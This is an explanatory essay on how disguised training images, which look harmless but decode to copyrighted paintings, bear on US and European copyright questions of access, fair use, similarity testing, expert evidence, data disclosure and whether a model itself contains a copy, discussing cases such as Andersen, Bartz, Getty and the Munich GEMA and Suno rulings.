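As of early December 2026, no known benchmark contains disguised images. The easiest way to start would be to make a few hundred disguised images for the SANA encoder, since MONET already provides 103.8 million latents to hide them among.

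## What a match shows in copyright law

Suppose an auditor finds a training image that looks like a water bottle but decodes to a copyrighted painting. How much that helps the painter in court depends on what the painter has to prove.

In the United States, an owner with no direct evidence of copying, such as an admission, usually has to show that the defendant had access to the work. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025), the owner can do this by showing that a chain of events made it reasonably possible that the defendant saw the work, or that the work circulated widely. Putting a work online isn't enough. In *Woodland v. Hill* (2025), Judge Lee rejected a claim against the rapper Lil Nas X by a man who had posted similar photographs on Instagram, because the man had not plausibly alleged that the rapper had access to them.

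Finding the work in a training set is much stronger evidence of access than either of these. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which artists filed in January 2023, the judge found the claim plausible enough to proceed because a search on haveibeentrained.com had found their images in LAION-5B, as Lu and colleagues describe. Nearly four years later, the court still hasn't decided whether anyone infringed. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026, and the judge will hear arguments on summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) on 29 September 2027. There is no trial date. The copyright claims are against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway.

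An owner who can't show access must instead show that the two works are "strikingly similar", meaning so alike that independent creation is virtually impossible. Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, notes that this standard is hard to meet. In the case it discusses, an owner who said the television series *Penny Dreadful* had copied her characters failed to meet it. But a painter might meet it if a generator reproduced one of their paintings in detail, and would then not need to find the disguised image. So a match in the dataset matters most when the output resembles the work less closely.

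### The acknowledgment proposal

Lu and colleagues propose a broader idea of access, which they call acknowledgment. Any training image with a latent similar to the protected work's would count as acknowledging the work, even if it looks different. Their reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. A latent diffusion model learns from the latents of its training images, not from their pixels.
2. A disguised image has nearly the same latent as the protected work.
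3. Training on the disguised image therefore has nearly the same effect as training on the work.
4. Training on the work counts as access to it.
5. Training on the disguised image should therefore count as access too.

The first three steps are technical, and their results depend on the encoder. The same file can count as acknowledgment of a work for one generator but not for another that uses a different encoder or none.

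The weak point is the inference from step 4 to step 5. Training on a work counts as access because the developer must first have obtained a copy of it. But acknowledgment concerns the work's effect on the model, not how the work reached the defendant, which is what access usually refers to. The two usually occur together, but in several situations they don't.

A match can arise by coincidence. Copyright law allows independent creation, so a person who makes a similar picture without copying doesn't infringe. Two tourists who photograph the Taj Mahal from the same spot in the same light may produce photographs with similar latents. If a developer licenses one of them and trains on it, the definition implies that the developer has acknowledged the other. Decoding doesn't help, because the result would resemble both photographs. Lu and colleagues give no general threshold for how similar two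 latents must be, so each side's expert could argue for a different one.

A developer may also collect a disguised image without knowing that it hides a painting. Intent isn't an element of direct infringement in the United States, although innocence can reduce damages. But it is hard to say that the developer had access to the painting, meaning a reasonable possibility of viewing it, because nobody could have seen it by looking at the image.

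The painter could argue that the disguised image is itself a copy of the painting. The US Copyright Act defines a copy as an object from which people can perceive a work either directly or with the aid of a machine, and the decoder is such a machine. The developer would then have possessed a copy in the ordinary sense, and the painter wouldn't need the idea of acknowledgment. One objection is that someone could build a machine to turn any file into any picture, but the generator's developer trained its decoder on ordinary images, not to extract this painting. No court is known to have considered the question.

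In the third situation, someone disguised the work on purpose. The published method starts from the protected work, so whoever made the disguise had the work. If that person worked for the developer, the developer had access in the ordinary sense, and acknowledgment adds nothing. If a stranger made the image and posted it online, a chain of events leads from the painting to the dataset, but the developer may never have seen the painting. Acknowledgment therefore matters mainly when the developer is innocent, which is also when it is hardest to justify. It could even reward a dishonest owner who plants disguised copies of their own work where developers are likely to collect them.

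Copyright generally doesn't protect style. In the *Starry Night* experiment, a match would show acknowledgment of the particular hidden pictures, such as the repainted Taj Mahal, but new pictures that share only the style would still not infringe. A match would therefore do little to help a painter who objects to having their style imitated.

### Fair use

US law excuses some copying as fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the work's market. Lu and colleagues believe acknowledgment would not change this doctrine. They assume that reproducing a protected work is not fair use even when the developer trained on it openly. When the image is disguised, the developer appears not to have used the work, so fair use doesn't come up. The dispute is then about whether the output is original, which acknowledgment lets the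 owner challenge.

This argument covers only outputs that reproduce the work. Much of the current litigation is about whether training itself is fair use, whatever the model produces, and courts have disagreed. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) contrasts two rulings from 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the court rejected the fair use defence because the use was commercial and not transformative, and a market for licensing training data existed. The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that training doesn't automatically qualify as fair use.

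The question is also before a New York court in the combined cases against OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports the plaintiffs, argues in a brief opposing OpenAI's request for summary judgment that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. If courts accept this, a developer who disguised works to get past an audit would probably have a weaker defence than one who collected a disguised image by accident.

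Lu and colleagues are therefore probably right that the doctrine would stay the same but apply to more cases. Once training on a disguised image counts as using the work, the developer can argue that the use was fair.

### What the two-step test leaves open

A positive result shows that the dataset contains an image whose latent is close to the protected work's and decodes to something that looks like the work. An infringement case raises further questions that need other evidence.

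| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Did the developer train on this image? | Records of which images the developer filtered out, and which encoder was in use |
| Who made it, and why? | Upload history, internal messages, the developer's data-processing code |
| Did the model learn the work from it? | Generated pictures that show the work, or membership tests, which are unreliable for a single image |
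| Does an output infringe? | A comparison of that output with the work |

The decoded picture could easily mislead a jury. The autoencoder produces it from a file in the dataset, without the diffusion model, but jurors who watch a painting emerge from a photograph of a bottle may assume that the generator drew it. The jury should compare the painting with a picture that the generator made.

### How courts judge similarity

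*Andersen* is before a federal court in California, which follows the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Fenwick's *Ink-Signed & Sealed* explains the Ninth Circuit's two-part test for substantial similarity. The extrinsic test covers objective similarities between the works, excluding elements that copyright doesn't protect. Under the intrinsic test, the jury decides whether an ordinary person would find the works similar overall. A copyright owner has to satisfy both.

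Court findings on substantial similarity are hard to predict. Lu and colleagues cite *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures*, a 1987 case about a film poster that resembled a magazine cover, as a sign that the standard for images is fairly broad. But in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, a jury found that a tattoo of Miles Davis by the tattoo artist Kat Von D was not substantially similar to the photograph she had based it on. The Ninth Circuit refused to overturn the verdict in January 2026 because it regards the intrinsic test as a matter for juries, according to IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz*. The panel left that test in place, although Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that two of the judges criticised it and one pointed out that it favours defendants. A defendant can often appeal on the extrinsic test, but an owner has almost no way to challenge a jury's finding that the works aren't similar.

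Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, try to automate the comparison with AI models that can read both images and text. The procedure borrows a test that courts developed for software:

1. A model describes both pictures in terms of elements such as composition, colours and theme.
2. Another model removes the elements that copyright doesn't protect, such as generic ideas and common patterns.
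3. Three models each score the similarity of what remains from 0 to 1 and give reasons. They then read one another's scores and reasons and may revise their own, for up to five rounds.
4. A final model weighs the discussion and gives a score. A score above a threshold counts as infringement.

The models also see a few pairs of pictures that people have already scored. Liu and colleagues compared the method with two copy detectors, SSCD and PDF-Emb, on three test sets. The first has 4,000 pairs of real and generated images from the larger D-Rep dataset, each rated by people for similarity from 0 to 5. A rating of 4 or more counts as infringement. PDF-Emb had been trained on 36,000 other pairs from D-Rep. The other two sets contain generated pictures of ten cartoon characters and ten artworks.

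| Accuracy | D-Rep | Cartoon characters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 43.7% | 58.3% | 90.0% |
| PDF-Emb | 79.9% | 61.7% | 81.7% |
| CopyJudge | 75.7% | 91.7% | 93.3% |

The D-Rep result is weaker than it looks. The published scores imply that only about 27% of the pairs count as infringing, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 73% of the time. They also imply that CopyJudge caught slightly under half of the infringing pairs. The results on the smaller sets are better, but each set has only 60 generated pictures, and CopyJudge's lead over SSCD on artworks is two pictures. Liu and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave each method its best score.

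The larger difficulty is what counts as a correct answer. D-Rep's raters judged how similar two pictures were, which is different from deciding a copyright case. Liu and colleagues picked the infringing examples in the smaller sets themselves. They did not compare CopyJudge with any jury verdict, and they say that a full evaluation needs more data with detailed human judgements. For now, the tool is better suited to sorting large numbers of outputs for a lawyer to review. Liu and colleagues also leave the question of access out of their scope.

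### Technical evidence in court

Courts have not yet had to rely much on technical tests to establish what a developer trained on. Ertan and colleagues point out that the *Bartz* decision rested on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model's behaviour. They expect later cases to need such analysis because other defendants will admit less.

Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a US federal judge can exclude unreliable expert evidence. Judges usually consider factors such as whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it is wrong and how widely the field accepts it. Ertan and colleagues focus on one aspect of reliability, whether a defendant could have defeated the test by altering the training data. Membership tests on language models fail this requirement because rewording the training data can defeat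 them, as described earlier.

The two-step test does better on some of these points. It was published at a peer-reviewed conference, and the defendant's expert can run the same encoder and decoder on the same file and should get the same picture. The two sides would therefore have little reason to argue about what the file decodes to, but they would still argue about whether the match could be a coincidence. The published error rates come from too few images to settle that. A detailed match with a distinctive painting would be persuasive anyway, but a match with a simple logo would be much easier to dispute.

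A negative result is weak evidence for the defence unless the search used the right encoder on the complete dataset.

### Getting access to the data

The two-step test requires the training images, and for a closed dataset a court order is the main way to get them. Shen and colleagues report that in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a US court allowed authors to inspect OpenAI's training data. Looking at the images won't reveal a disguised copy, so the copyright owner in an image case should also ask for the encoder, any stored latents, and the code that prepared the images.

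A copyright owner usually gets an order to inspect the training data only after a claim has survived the first attempt to dismiss it. The artists in *Andersen* reached that stage with help from a public search that found their images. If the dataset contains only a disguised copy, that search finds nothing, and the owner may lack the evidence needed to get the inspection that would reveal the copy. A strikingly similar output is another kind of evidence the owner could use.

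Disclosure laws don't solve the problem, because the summaries they require don't show whether a particular work was included. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, and Kochetkov notes that this summary is copyright owners' only routine source of information. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025, and the requirement took effect that August. Shen and colleagues report that the Commission can impose fines from August 2026.

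California's AB 2013 asks developers to state whether their datasets contain copyrighted material. The first draft required "a description" of the data, which became "a high-level summary" after industry objected. No agency has the specific job of enforcing the law. Shen and colleagues expect the state to rely on its unfair competition law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private owner can sue only over harm from the failure to disclose, not over the training itself, and can't collect those penalties.

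OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have posted statements under the law. Google wrote that its datasets may include copyrighted material, but an individual artist can learn almost nothing from that. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech.

The United Kingdom has no comparable duty to publish a summary. Kochetkov reviewed 40 laws, rulings and policy documents from 2019 to June 2026, mainly from the EU and the United States but also from the UK and China. None creates a general duty for developers to acknowledge to authors that their work was used in training.

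### Whether the model itself contains a copy

A copyright owner who can't inspect the dataset may be able to argue that the model is itself a copy of the work. Courts in Britain and Germany have reached opposite conclusions about this.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the English High Court ruled in November 2025 that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the model doesn't store the images it learned from. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. No judgment was known as of early December.

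The Munich regional court took the other view in the same month as the High Court. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics that its models could reproduce. The court held that lyrics memorised in a model are reproductions of the originals. No appeal decision was known as of early December 2026.

The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026, in a case about six compositions. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court found that Suno infringed copyright by copying the music for training, by memorising it in the model, by offering the model to the public and through the model's outputs. The judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some of the original but still count as copies. They heard research on extracting training data from models.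 Because the training took place in the United States, they also applied American fair use law, and rejected the fair use defence. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno must pay damages.

In a related case against Google, an adviser to the European Union's highest court has suggested that the company could be liable when its Gemini assistant reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion is about outputs, not whether the model contains copies, and it doesn't bind the judges.

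These differences affect how much a disguised image matters. If the Munich court's reasoning applied to an image generator, an owner who could get the model to reproduce the painting would have proved that the model contains a copy, whatever the training images looked like. The dataset match would only help explain how the copy got there. Under the High Court's reasoning in *Getty*, even an undisguised copy in the dataset would not make the model an infringing copy, so the owner would need to prove infringement in training or in the outputs.
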